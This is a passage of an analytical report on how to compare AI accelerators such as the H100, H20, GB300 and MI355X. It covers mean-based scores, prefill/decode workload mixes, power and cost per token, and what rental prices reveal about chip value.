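Computer 3 finishes the work 25 times as fast as Computer 1, yet Computer 1's arithmetic mean is ten times as high. Only the harmonic mean, which is total work divided by total time, is consistent with the running times. Smith treats the time needed for a given amount of work as the ultimate measure of performance, and dismisses peak figures as useless for predicting the speed of real programs.

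*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends the geometric mean for speeds given relative to a reference machine. With an arithmetic mean, the comparison between two chips depends on which one is the reference. Relative to the H100, the H20's datasheet ratios are 0.15 for prefill and 1.19 for small-batch decode, and their arithmetic mean makes an H20 worth 0.67 H100s. Relative to the H20, the H100's ratios are 6.7 and 0.84, with a mean of 3.8, which makes an H20 worth only 0.27 H100s. The geometric mean gives 0.42 whichever chip is the reference.

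Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track running time. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, shows that Computers 1 and 2, which tie on the geometric mean, would take equally long only if Program 1 ran 100 times as often as Program 2.

Using the geometric mean to score AI chips involves the same hidden assumption. The H20's geometric mean of 0.42 is correct only if decode takes up 74% of the H100's time. For the H200, whose ratios are 1.0 and 1.43, the geometric mean is correct if decode takes up 54%. Ranking all three chips by geometric mean would therefore compare them on different workloads. Smith's remedy is to add up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total.

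### Weighting the datasheet figures

A geometric mean can also combine hardware figures directly, without any benchmark:

score = (throughput ratio)^a × (bandwidth ratio)^b × (capacity ratio)^c

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. In *Generalized Utility Metrics for Supercomputers*, Strohmaier (2013) proposed a score of this kind that combines performance, memory size and power. To narrow down the weights, he asked which upgrade would make a system twice as useful, such as doubling its performance and adding enough memory for larger jobs. Each answer fixes one weight and leaves at least two for the user to choose.

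The H20's score depends on the weights, which can't be determined from a datasheet. With equal weights, it scores 0.60. With half the weight on throughput and a quarter on each memory figure, it scores 0.42. If the memory figures share the remaining weight equally, the H20 scores higher than the H100 when throughput's weight is below about 9%.

The formula also assumes that a large enough surplus of one resource can make up for any shortage of another. Groq's first LPU has 19% of the H100's 16-bit throughput, 24 times its bandwidth and 0.3% of its capacity. It scores 2.1 on throughput and bandwidth alone, and 0.24 with capacity included. A single LPU cannot run Llama 3 70B, so neither score describes its performance on that model.

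Fitting the weights to data may not help much. Carrington, Laurenzano and Snavely, in *How Well Can Simple Metrics Represent the Performance of HPC Applications?*, tried weighted sums of simple measurements on real scientific programs. Even with optimized weights, the sums predicted performance poorly. Predictions that combined a trace of each program with the machine's measured speeds were 80% accurate on average.

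### Counting only the scarcest resource

Taking the minimum of several measurements avoids having to weight them. The step-time formula already works this way, because a chip's scarcest resource limits its speed and a surplus of any other resource adds none. This is roughly correct within a single phase, such as decode. For example, *SPAD* proposes a decode chip with much less arithmetic capacity than an H100 and a die 36% smaller. In simulation, it kept 97% of the H100's decode performance, though it could fall behind at batch sizes of 256 or more.

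Taking the minimum of the ratios between two chips can mislead because it ignores what the job needs. By this method the H20 scores 0.15 against the H100 for every workload, because arithmetic throughput is its worst ratio. That score is fair only for a job that uses arithmetic and memory in the same proportions as the H100 provides them. In small-batch decode, most of the H100's arithmetic units are idle, so the H20 loses points for lacking throughput the job wouldn't use.

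McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, adds the arithmetic time to the memory time:

balanced throughput = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ peak throughput + x ÷ memory bandwidth)

Here x is the number of bytes the workload moves per operation. Unlike Strohmaier's weights, x is a measurable property of the program. McCalpin tested the formula on 939 published results from a standard suite of scientific programs and got a typical error of 16%. But he had chosen x to fit those same results, so the error on new programs could be larger.

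Adding the two times, as McCalpin's formula does, assumes that a chip never calculates while it reads, whereas the minimum assumes perfect overlap. Real chips fall somewhere in between. Under McCalpin's formula, the H20 beats the H100 on workloads with fewer than about 17 operations per byte, which for short conversations in 8-bit means a batch of up to 8. With perfect overlap, it stays ahead up to 88 operations per byte, or a batch of 44.

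### Adding up the time of each phase

Prefill and decode of the same request cannot overlap, so for a whole job their times do add up:

relative speed = 1 ÷ Σ(share of the reference chip's time ÷ speed ratio on that phase)

Suppose a job takes an H100 100 seconds, half of it in prefill. The H20 would take 50 ÷ 0.15 = 333 seconds for prefill and 50 ÷ 1.19 = 42 seconds for decode, or 375 seconds in total, so its relative speed is 100 ÷ 375 = 0.27. The time shares have to come from the reference chip, the H100, because they differ on the H20, where prefill takes 89% of the time.

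| Decode's share of the H100's time | Relative speed of the H20 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 97% | about 1 |
| 100% | 1.19 |

The H20 is faster overall than the H100 only when decode takes more than about 97% of the H100's time. A single user can reach that share with a fairly short answer. With Llama 3 70B and a 2,000-token prompt, the H20 takes 0.8 seconds longer in prefill but saves 3.4 milliseconds on each token of the answer, so it is faster once the answer exceeds about 240 tokens. If eight conversations share each reading of the weights, the saving per token is an eighth as large, and the answers have to exceed about 1,900 tokens.

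The score is only as accurate as the speed ratios used to calculate it. When eight pooled chips fill their memory with conversations of 4,096 tokens, the H20's decode ratio is 0.47 instead of 1.19, and its score is below 1 for any mix of prefill and decode. The prefill ratio of 0.15 may be too low. In the tests by Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, an H200 server, which has the same peak throughput as an H100 server, did prefill only 2.6 times as fast as an H20 server. That implies a ratio of about 0.38, which would raise the H20's score for an even split to 0.58 and lower its break-even point to 91% decode.

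Adding times also limits how much a large speedup on one operation can raise the overall score. Golden and colleagues found that Groq's chip ran some operations up to 300 times as fast as the H100. If such an operation takes a tenth of the H100's time on a job, a 300-fold speedup makes the whole job only 1.11 times as fast.

Measured ratios for both phases are rare. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives them for five accelerators from unnamed vendors, compared with a server of eight H100s. Each prompt had 64,000 tokens, 90% of them already cached, and each answer had 512. The table's last three columns apply the workload-mix formula to the paper's figures.

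| Chip | Prefill ratio | Decode ratio | Score, 80% prefill | Score, 50% prefill | Score, 20% prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.81 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.59 |

Chips A and C swap ranks as the mix changes, but Wang and colleagues tested them on different models, so a close comparison between the two is unreliable. Chip E beats the H100 whenever prefill takes less than 69% of the H100's time. Chips B and D have the two lowest scores in all three mixes.

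### Splitting the phases between chips

All these scores assume that each chip runs both prefill and decode. If a provider splits the two across separate chips, an H20 that only decodes is worth 1.19 H100s at small batch sizes, however much prefill the workload contains.

A provider that splits 100 H100s evenly between prefill and decode can replace the 50 decode chips with 42 H20s and get the same output. If every chip in this mixed group ran whole jobs instead, the 42 H20s would add only as much as 11 H100s, and the group would equal 61 H100s. Adding a 43rd H20 to the split group would contribute almost nothing, because decode no longer limits the group's output and an H20 used for prefill is worth only 0.15 of an H100. A chip's score therefore depends on which other chips the provider owns.

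Moving the KV cache between the groups adds another term to the sum. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* modelled moving prefill from Groq chips to A100s. This saved at least 2 milliseconds per prompt token and the transfer took at most 0.21 milliseconds, so in the model the split was always faster than using Groq chips alone. Wang and colleagues ran prefill on H100s and decode on H200s in another data centre, with a few decode chips beside the H100s. When little of a prompt was already cached and most of its KV cache had to be transferred, these nearby decode chips started the answer during the transfer. This setup's benefit-cost ratio was up to 37.5% higher than with one type of chip in one place.

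The best assignment also depends on prices. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested prefill on linked cards from Tenstorrent, which use cheaper memory than HBM. For prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, they were at least 1.33 times as fast as the A100, and each card costs about a tenth as much. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) found in simulations that the cheapest arrangement was one A100 for prefill and three H100s for decode, although the H100 has far more arithmetic throughput. The H100 cost 1.82 times as much but decoded 2.5 times as many requests, and a single A100 could handle all the prefill. Splitting the phases was not possible if users had to get their first token within 100 milliseconds.

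Splitting prefill and decode between separate groups of GPUs does not always help. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated eight models on rented GPUs with a fixed hourly budget. Separate groups did better for all eight models when answers were 100 times as long as prompts, but for only four when answers and prompts were equally long.

### Proposals for AI chips

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares chips by the cost of matching a cluster in both peak throughput and memory bandwidth, which avoids having to weight the two measurements. It compares the B300 with the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip that Nvidia reportedly planned for China. The B30A was expected to have half the throughput and half the bandwidth, so matching one B300 takes two B30As. IFP estimates that servers would cost 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as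 much. Weighted by their shares of a B300 cluster's cost (71%, 19% and 10%), these figures give a total of 1.24 times the cost. IFP describes its numbers as high-level estimates.

This works well because the B30A halves both figures. But matching an H100 in both takes 6.7 H20s, which together have eight times the H100's bandwidth, and the method would count the cost of all of it. In its later report on the H200, IFP kept two separate scores. The H200 offers about 70% of the B300's 8-bit throughput per dollar, which matters most for training, and about the same bandwidth per dollar, which matters most for inference. Because the H200 is not clearly ahead on either, the B300 is level or better under any weighting, and the weights affect only the size of its lead.

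*Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) proposes a more general unit of computing work, based on how many bits of information an operation's output carries about its inputs. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers would count for at most 16 bits, while checking which of them is larger would count for at most one, because the answer is yes or no. Multiplying by a known zero would count for nothing, so chipmakers could not inflate the figure with sparsity. For dense arithmetic, the measure is close to TPP. Because the H100 and H20 use the same number formats, the H20's peak would still be 15% of the H100's. The proposal improves the unit for arithmetic but does not address the trade-off with memory.

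Farhan Shafiq, a chip engineer, and Katherine Biewer, a compute-governance researcher, argue against any single measure. They point out that peak figures leave out how much of a chip its software can use, and that tracking HBM bandwidth misses designs such as Groq's, which have no HBM. They also argue that a FLOP means different things on different chips, citing a FuriosaAI design that works on larger blocks of data than ordinary matrix multiplication does. That example is weaker, because the chip does the same additions and multiplications and gains by moving less data for each one.

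Shafiq and Biewer instead propose a separate model for each type of architecture, covering the bottlenecks in its design, manufacturing and deployment. A forecaster could then ask what would happen if, say, a new packaging process let SRAM chips hold much larger models. They have not yet published a detailed method. Separate models would also not produce a total, because adding GPUs to wafer-scale chips still requires a conversion rate between them. Shafiq and Biewer expect GPU-like designs to remain dominant until about 2028, and accept that treating all chips as one family may not cause large errors before then.

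## Converting performance into watts and total cost

The best measure for comparing two chips depends on what limits the buyer. If chips are hard to get, it is work delivered per chip. If the buyer's building has a fixed grid connection, it is work per watt, and if money is the limit, it is work per dollar.

The choice can change how chips rank. SemiAnalysis uses its AgentX test to compare Nvidia's GB300 with AMD's MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Tokens are very cheap in this test because most of each prompt is already cached.

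| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip (GB300; MI355X) | Million tokens per second per megawatt (GB300; MI355X) | Cents per million tokens (GB300; MI355X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 67,911; 36,512 | 32.0; 17.5 | 0.9; 1.1 |
| 124 | 20,420; 16,609 | 9.6; 7.9 | 3.1; 2.5 |
| 170 | 8,828; 5,434 | 4.2; 2.6 | 7.3; 7.7 |

At 124 tokens per second per user, the GB300 delivers 23% more tokens per chip than the MI355X and 21% more per megawatt, but each token costs 25% more. For a very large cloud company, owning a GB300 costs $2.31 per hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and owning an MI355X costs $1.50, according to its *AMD Instinct MI355X*. The GB300 therefore has to deliver more than 1.54 times as many tokens to cost less per token. It does so at 78 and 170 tokens per second per user, but not at 124. The same happens with another model, GLM 5.3, at 224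 tokens per second per user, where the GB300 delivers 29% more tokens per chip but each token costs 20% more, according to SemiAnalysis.

A smaller customer would rank the two differently. At the retail rates SemiAnalysis lists, $5.00 per hour for the GB300 and $2.10 for the MI355X, the MI355X is cheaper at all three speeds in the table. Small differences, such as the GB300's 5% cost advantage at 170, mean little because of how SemiAnalysis counts chips in some disaggregated setups.

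### From chip ratings to megawatts

Chipmakers publish a power rating for each chip, called thermal design power, which server builders use to work out how much heat the cooling has to remove. A data centre also needs power for host processors, network cards and cooling. SemiAnalysis adds each chip's share of that power to its rating to get an all-in figure. The table includes SemiAnalysis' figures from *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* and *NVIDIA B300*.

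| Chip | Rating (W) | All-in power (W) | Overhead (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 700 | 1,370 | 670 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 1,870 | 670 |
| B300 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 700 |
| MI355X | 1,400 | 2,090 | 690 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 2,120 | 720 |

The overhead is about 700 watts per chip, whatever the chip's size. It nearly doubles the H200's power but raises the GB300's by only half, so a comparison based on chip power ratings overstates the efficiency of smaller chips relative to larger ones. The GB300 has 1.26 times the H200's peak 8-bit throughput per watt of rated power, but 1.63 times as much per watt when the overhead is included.

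Tokens per megawatt follow directly:

tokens per second per megawatt = tokens per second per chip × 1,000 ÷ all-in kilowatts per chip

One megawatt supports 472 GB300s at 20,420 tokens per second each, or 478 MI355Xs at 16,609 each. Multiplying gives the 9.6 million and 7.9 million tokens per second per megawatt in the first table.

These figures use the power an operator has to reserve, which can differ a lot from the power the chips actually draw. Heavy arithmetic pushes chips to their power limits, as it did with the B300s at the Allen Institute for AI. For this reason, SemiAnalysis expected the MI355X to be at least 20% slower in 6-bit arithmetic than in 4-bit, although the two formats have the same peak FLOPs.

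Memory-bound decode has the opposite effect, because idle arithmetic units use less power. Yuan and Long therefore assume that a server with eight H100s draws 5 kilowatts during decode, less than the chips' combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis's all-in figure for eight H200s, which have the same rating, is about 11 kilowatts of reserved power. The 5 kilowatts may leave out cooling, but the gap is large enough to matter, because metered power determines the electricity bill while reserved power determines how many chips fit in a building. An operator confident that its chips will stay well below their limits can install more of them, but may have to slow them down if the workload changes.

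### Rubin's gain per megawatt

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published the first measured results for a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Running DeepSeek-R1, the rack produced up to 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a GB200 rack at the same speed per user.

The GB200 result dated from 2025, and software had improved considerably since then. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures with SemiAnalysis's own July 2026 tests of Nvidia's older racks. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at around 200. Even against the 2025 GB200 result, the 10-fold gain holds only near 150 tokens per second per user. At low speeds the gain is less than threefold.

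The claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt comes from the same article, not from Nvidia. The introduction gives this as the gain over the GB200, but the detailed comparison gives it as the gain over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user. The GB200 cannot reach that speed, and the tested GB300 setup can go no faster. For an ordinary chatbot, the factor of two is a better guide.

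Rubin's lead per dollar is smaller because the chip costs more to own, at $3.57 per hour compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200 in that article. Tokens from the GB200 cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about 3 times as much at 200 to 250. Only the Blackwell results are independent. CoreWeave ran the Rubin tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

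Nvidia claims a much larger gain for Rubin, up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* adds that tokens cost 35 times less. Nvidia measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. In SemiAnalysis's published results, the GB300 delivers 4.2 million tokens per second per megawatt at 170 tokens per second per user. Thirty times that would be about 125 million, roughly four times what the GB300 delivers at the much easier speed of 78 tokens per second per user. Nvidia probably compared Rubin with a slower GB300 result, or used a stricter definition of speed that includes the wait for the first token. The title of a SemiAnalysis article gives an even larger figure for Rubin, 67 times better performance per dollar in agentic work. Gains this large probably come from comparing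 the systems at speeds the older one can barely reach.

Differences in memory capacity can also inflate such ratios. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,490 GB in 4-bit format, while a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory. The H200 does poorly on Kimi K3 largely because the model does not fit on one server.

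### The cost of a token

Total cost of ownership, or TCO, covers buying, housing, powering and running a chip over its service life. Dividing it by the tokens the chip delivers gives the cost per token:

a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

cost per hour = installed price × a ÷ 8,760 + power × (electricity price + hosting) + staff

cost per million tokens = cost per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilization)

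The service life is n years, and r is the yearly cost of capital, the interest or return that lenders and investors expect. The factor a is the yearly payment that repays one dollar over n years with interest at rate r. A year has 8,760 hours. The installed price includes the chip's share of the server and network. Power is all-in power in kilowatts, and hosting is the cost of the building per kilowatt per hour. Utilization is the share of time that the chip does useful work at its measured speed.

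This example assumes a five-year service life, a 10% cost of capital, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, hosting at 15 cents per kilowatt per hour, and 5 cents per chip per hour for staff and repairs. Installed prices of $57,500 for the GB300 and $30,800 for the MI355X then reproduce SemiAnalysis's hourly costs. These prices are rough estimates and would change with the other inputs. The GB300 price is plausible because Epoch AI's data imply about $42,000 for the module without its server.

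| Cost per chip per hour | GB300 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and capital | $1.73 | $0.93 |
| Electricity | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Hosting | $0.32 | $0.31 |
| Staff and repairs | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | $2.31 | $1.50 |

The next table gives the cost per million tokens at 124 tokens per second per user. The base case assumes the chips are always busy, and each other row changes one input.

| Case | GB300 (cents) | MI355X (cents) |
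|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Service life of seven years | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Service life of three years | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Utilization of 50% | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Electricity at 20 cents | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Free electricity | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Utilization affects the cost per token most. Halving it doubles the cost, or slightly less in practice because idle chips draw less power. Retiring the chips after three years instead of five adds 39% to the cost for the GB300 and 32% for the MI355X, while doubling the electricity price adds only 9% and 14%. The MI355X is cheaper in every row, but it would lose this advantage if its utilization fell below 80% of the GB300's. That could easily happen to a cloud company whose customers have written their software for Nvidia chips.

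Throughput varies even more than these inputs. Raising the GB300's speed from 78 to 170 tokens per second per user makes its tokens about eight times as expensive. In a more extreme example from Yuan and Long, with the same cost per chip-hour, DeepSeek-R1's output tokens cost $21 per million on a single eight-H100 server with 16 users and $0.26 per million on a 96-H100 cluster with expert parallelism. As with their MFU figures, this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of scale.

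Yuan and Long's server costs $350,000 to buy and about $21 per hour to own, of which only $1 is electricity, even at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to $2.62 per chip per hour, compared with $1.17 in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Much of the difference arises because Yuan and Long spread the purchase price over a two-year service life. With five years, their formula would give $1.12, though it leaves out financing, hosting and staff.

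A chip's cost per token also depends on the model. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares several chips at 50 tokens per second per user. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B200 was the cheapest chip tested, and the MI355X cost 138% more. With the larger Kimi K3, the MI355X was 40% cheaper than the B200, and the GB300 was 63% cheaper. But rack systems like the GB300 aren't always cheaper for big models. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, cost $1.41 per million tokens on the B300 and $2.10 on the GB300.

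Software can change these costs within weeks. A later edition of the cost comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, reports that GLM 5.3 had become 53% cheaper to run on the B200 since early October. A cost per token therefore has little use without the date, the model and the speed per user.

### When power is the limit

Electricity is only 9% of the GB300's hourly cost in the example, but the power supply can still limit what a company builds. A 100-megawatt site can power about 47,000 GB300s, which would cost $2.7 billion at the installed price above and use about $88 million of electricity a year. Doubling the electricity price would raise the hourly cost by about 9%, but the owner cannot run more chips than the grid connection supports, and a bigger connection can take years to get.

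An owner in this position may earn more from a chip with a higher cost per token. At 124 tokens per second per user, a megawatt of GB300s costs $1,090 per hour and a megawatt of MI355Xs costs $718. The GB300s produce 6.1 billion more tokens per hour for the additional $372, so the extra tokens cost 6.1 cents per million. If the owner can sell all its tokens for more than that, the GB300s earn more profit, even though their tokens cost more on average. At a lower price, the MI355Xs earn more. An owner with spare power can get the same output for less by buying more MI355Xs.

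Nvidia's focus on throughput per megawatt suits the first kind of owner. SiliconANGLE (2025) makes a similar argument for performance per watt, which it calls "Jensen's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, but only for busy sites that are short of power. It says the relationship weakens and can even reverse where capital or demand is the limit.

Over the long run, chips have improved faster per watt than per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power ratings of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 15 years and their release prices about every five. Their 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years, so peak throughput per watt doubled roughly every 1.6 years and peak throughput per dollar roughly every two.

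### Throughput per dollar of purchases

Epoch AI tracks a simpler measure, the TPP that each dollar of chip purchases buys. For each quarter, it divides the total TPP of all chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The result rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36 to 66%). Almost all of the growth came after mid-2024, as buyers switched to Blackwell.

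| Chip | TPP per dollar in late 2025 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's partly because Epoch AI prices them differently. For Nvidia, it uses the selling price, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is the right price for judging how much computing power Google gets for its money, but an outside customer would pay more.

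Outside customers can still save money with Google's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that the newer TPU v7 costs Google $1.03 per hour, and at that cost it delivers 77% more tokens per dollar than the B200 in one test. The figures imply that a large AI lab would pay about $1.21 per hour, and it would still get 50% more tokens per dollar.

That test favors the TPU. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran the model Qwen3.5 in 8-bit on both chips, and the 50% lead applies at only 20 tokens per second per user. At 100 tokens per second per user, the TPU produces about 14% fewer tokens per chip than the B200, but its tokens cost 18.1 cents per million, compared with 22.2 cents for the B200's. The TPU has no 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's chips keep their lead when they use 4-bit arithmetic.

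Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially from its figures, because TPP leaves out software, networks and memory bandwidth. Epoch's prices also cover only the chip or module, not the server or the power to run it. Epoch combines sales of the H100 and H200 and uses the H100's specifications for both, so its figures don't reflect the H200's extra memory.

The H20 shows how much omitting memory can matter. Its score of 0.32 implies a price of about $12,000, compared with the $26,000 Epoch AI uses for the H100 in 2025. At these prices, the H20 provides a third as much peak throughput per dollar as the H100, but about 2.6 times as much memory bandwidth and capacity.

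## Reading rental and resale prices as evidence of value

In Epoch AI's price data, an H20 costs about 46% as much as an H100. If buyers paid only for peak throughput, it would cost 15% as much. Buyers know their own workloads, so the prices they accept could be evidence of what a chip is worth, including its memory, without any benchmark.

Rental and resale prices are reliable evidence of a chip's value only if sellers compete, buyers know how well each chip runs their workload, and the contracts being compared differ only in the chip. Without competition, the price partly reflects the sellers' market power. Even when all three conditions hold, a price shows only what the chip is worth to the marginal buyer, who would go without it if the price rose slightly. Most other buyers value it more than they pay.

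### What a rental price covers

Most of the evidence comes from rentals, because few sales of used chips are public. Customers can rent a GPU by the hour, on demand or at a "spot" price that changes with supply, or sign a contract for months or years. They can rent from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from neoclouds, which specialise in GPUs.

Prices for the same chip vary widely. *AquiLLM* (2026) checked providers' websites in September 2026 and found the H100 at $2 to $3.50 per hour from specialists and $7 to $11 from hyperscalers. In November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* listed the H200 at $2.09 to $13.78. GMI Cloud, which rents out H100s for $2.00, attributes the high prices to the hyperscalers' overhead. It has an interest in saying so, but the chips are the same, so the difference must come from the service, the contract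 or weak competition.

Contract length matters about as much. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates CoreWeave's income at about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months. Five-year deals in the industry bring in $9.7 to $18.7 million. At 472 GB300s per megawatt, that is about $9.70 per chip-hour for the short contracts and $2.30 to $4.50 for the long ones. The conversion is rough because the deals cover different hardware and may not all define a megawatt the same way.

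Rental indexes combine these varied prices into one number per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted mean for the H100, A100 and B200 that takes one price per provider, gives hyperscalers more weight and rejects implausible jumps. For the H100, the firm also surveys contract prices. Silicon Data and Ornn publish rival indexes, and the results can differ. In May 2026, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 an hour and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide. Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53, 29% above the transaction index of $2.74 for the same week of October.

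The US futures regulator, the CFTC, has similar doubts about the price data. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the preliminary view that private deals account for most of the market's value and that dominant companies may have considerable power over prices. It adds that some indexes rely on rates that providers post themselves.

The regulator asked because exchanges want to sell futures on these indexes. CME Group (2026) announced H100 and B200 futures for 5 October, pending regulatory review. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes a contract for 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for one month. It settles in cash against Silicon Data's index, with dates up to 36 months ahead. GARP (2026) reports that Intercontinental Exchange has similar plans with Ornn. If people trade contracts for the distant months, the prices will show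 how fast traders expect an H100 to lose value, which today's rents cannot show.

### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

No single index covers all four chips for the whole period, so the table combines several. The Silicon Data figures come from *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. The Ornn figures come from the investor Tunguz and from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, on the Korean news site iNews24. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

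| Date | Index | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | SemiAnalysis | – | $6.62 | – | – |
| Last quarter of 2024 | SemiAnalysis | – | $3.91 | – | – |
| October 2025 | SemiAnalysis | – | $2.84 | – | – |
| 17 December 2025 | Silicon Data | $1.35 | $2.10 | – | – |
| Early March 2026 | Ornn | – | – | – | $2.31 |
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis | – | $2.80 | – | – |
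| Late April 2026 | Ornn | – | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn | – | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | – | $2.74 | – | – |
| 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes, implied price | – | – | – | $9.52 |

Levels from different indexes are not comparable. In December 2025, for example, SemiAnalysis had the H100 at $2.81, a third above Silicon Data's figure.

H100 rents fell until 2025 as supply caught up with demand. Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* reports that more than 300 providers entered the market. Rents began rising in early 2026. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out. An index can miss such a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index stayed near $2.80 the whole time, probably because a provider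 with nothing left to rent has little reason to change its posted price.

B200 rents more than doubled between early March and late April, while H200 rents rose more slowly. Tunguz connects the B200's rise with the release of new AI models, and treats its growing lead over the H200 as a sign that older chips were losing value, even though the H200 was renting for more than before. By September, H100 rents were also rising, by 22% in a month, apparently because companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips were renting older ones.

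The evidence for late November is contradictory. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh expects new US curbs on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to free up more chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus. But EconoTimes reports that prices for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose in the week to 28 November.

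The H100 could do the same arithmetic in 2026 as in 2023, so its rent on any given day is a poor measure of its capability. Dividing one chip's rent by another's from the same day and index removes the swings that affect both.

### What renters pay for memory

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic throughput, so the difference in their rents is the price of the H200's extra memory bandwidth and capacity. In Ornn's index for 7 September 2026, the H200 cost $1.28 (39%) more per hour than the H100, for 1.43 times the bandwidth and 1.76 times the capacity.

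Hardly any of the H200's 39% rental premium over the H100 comes from the owner's costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs a hyperscaler $1.22 per hour to own, about 5 cents more than an H100. The rest of the premium reflects what renters were willing to pay. The premium is also well within the range of measured speedups, since the H200 was about 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on gpt-oss 120B and about twice as fast on Llama 3.3 70B. At these rental prices, the H100 is the better deal for gpt-oss 120B and the H200 is the better deal for Llama 3.3 70B.

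One price difference isn't enough to tell how much renters paid for bandwidth and how much for capacity. The difference works out to 88 cents per hour for each extra TB/s if they cared only about bandwidth, or 2.1 cents per hour for each extra gigabyte if they cared only about capacity.

It can still narrow down the weights in the score that multiplies the three hardware ratios, if rents are proportional to that score. With b as the weight on bandwidth and c as the weight on capacity, a 39% premium requires

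1.43^b × 1.76^c = 1.39

If bandwidth matters but capacity doesn't, b is 0.92 and the weight on throughput is 0.08. If capacity matters but bandwidth doesn't, c is 0.58 and the weight on throughput is 0.42. Those weights make an H20 worth between 0.50 and 1.00 H100s. The next table repeats the calculation with list prices from GMI Cloud and another provider, Lambda, as recorded in Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index*.

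| Source | H100 | H200 | Premium | Weight on throughput | Value of an H20 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, 28 February 2026 | $2.99 | $3.29 | 10% | 0.73–0.83 | 0.21–0.26 |
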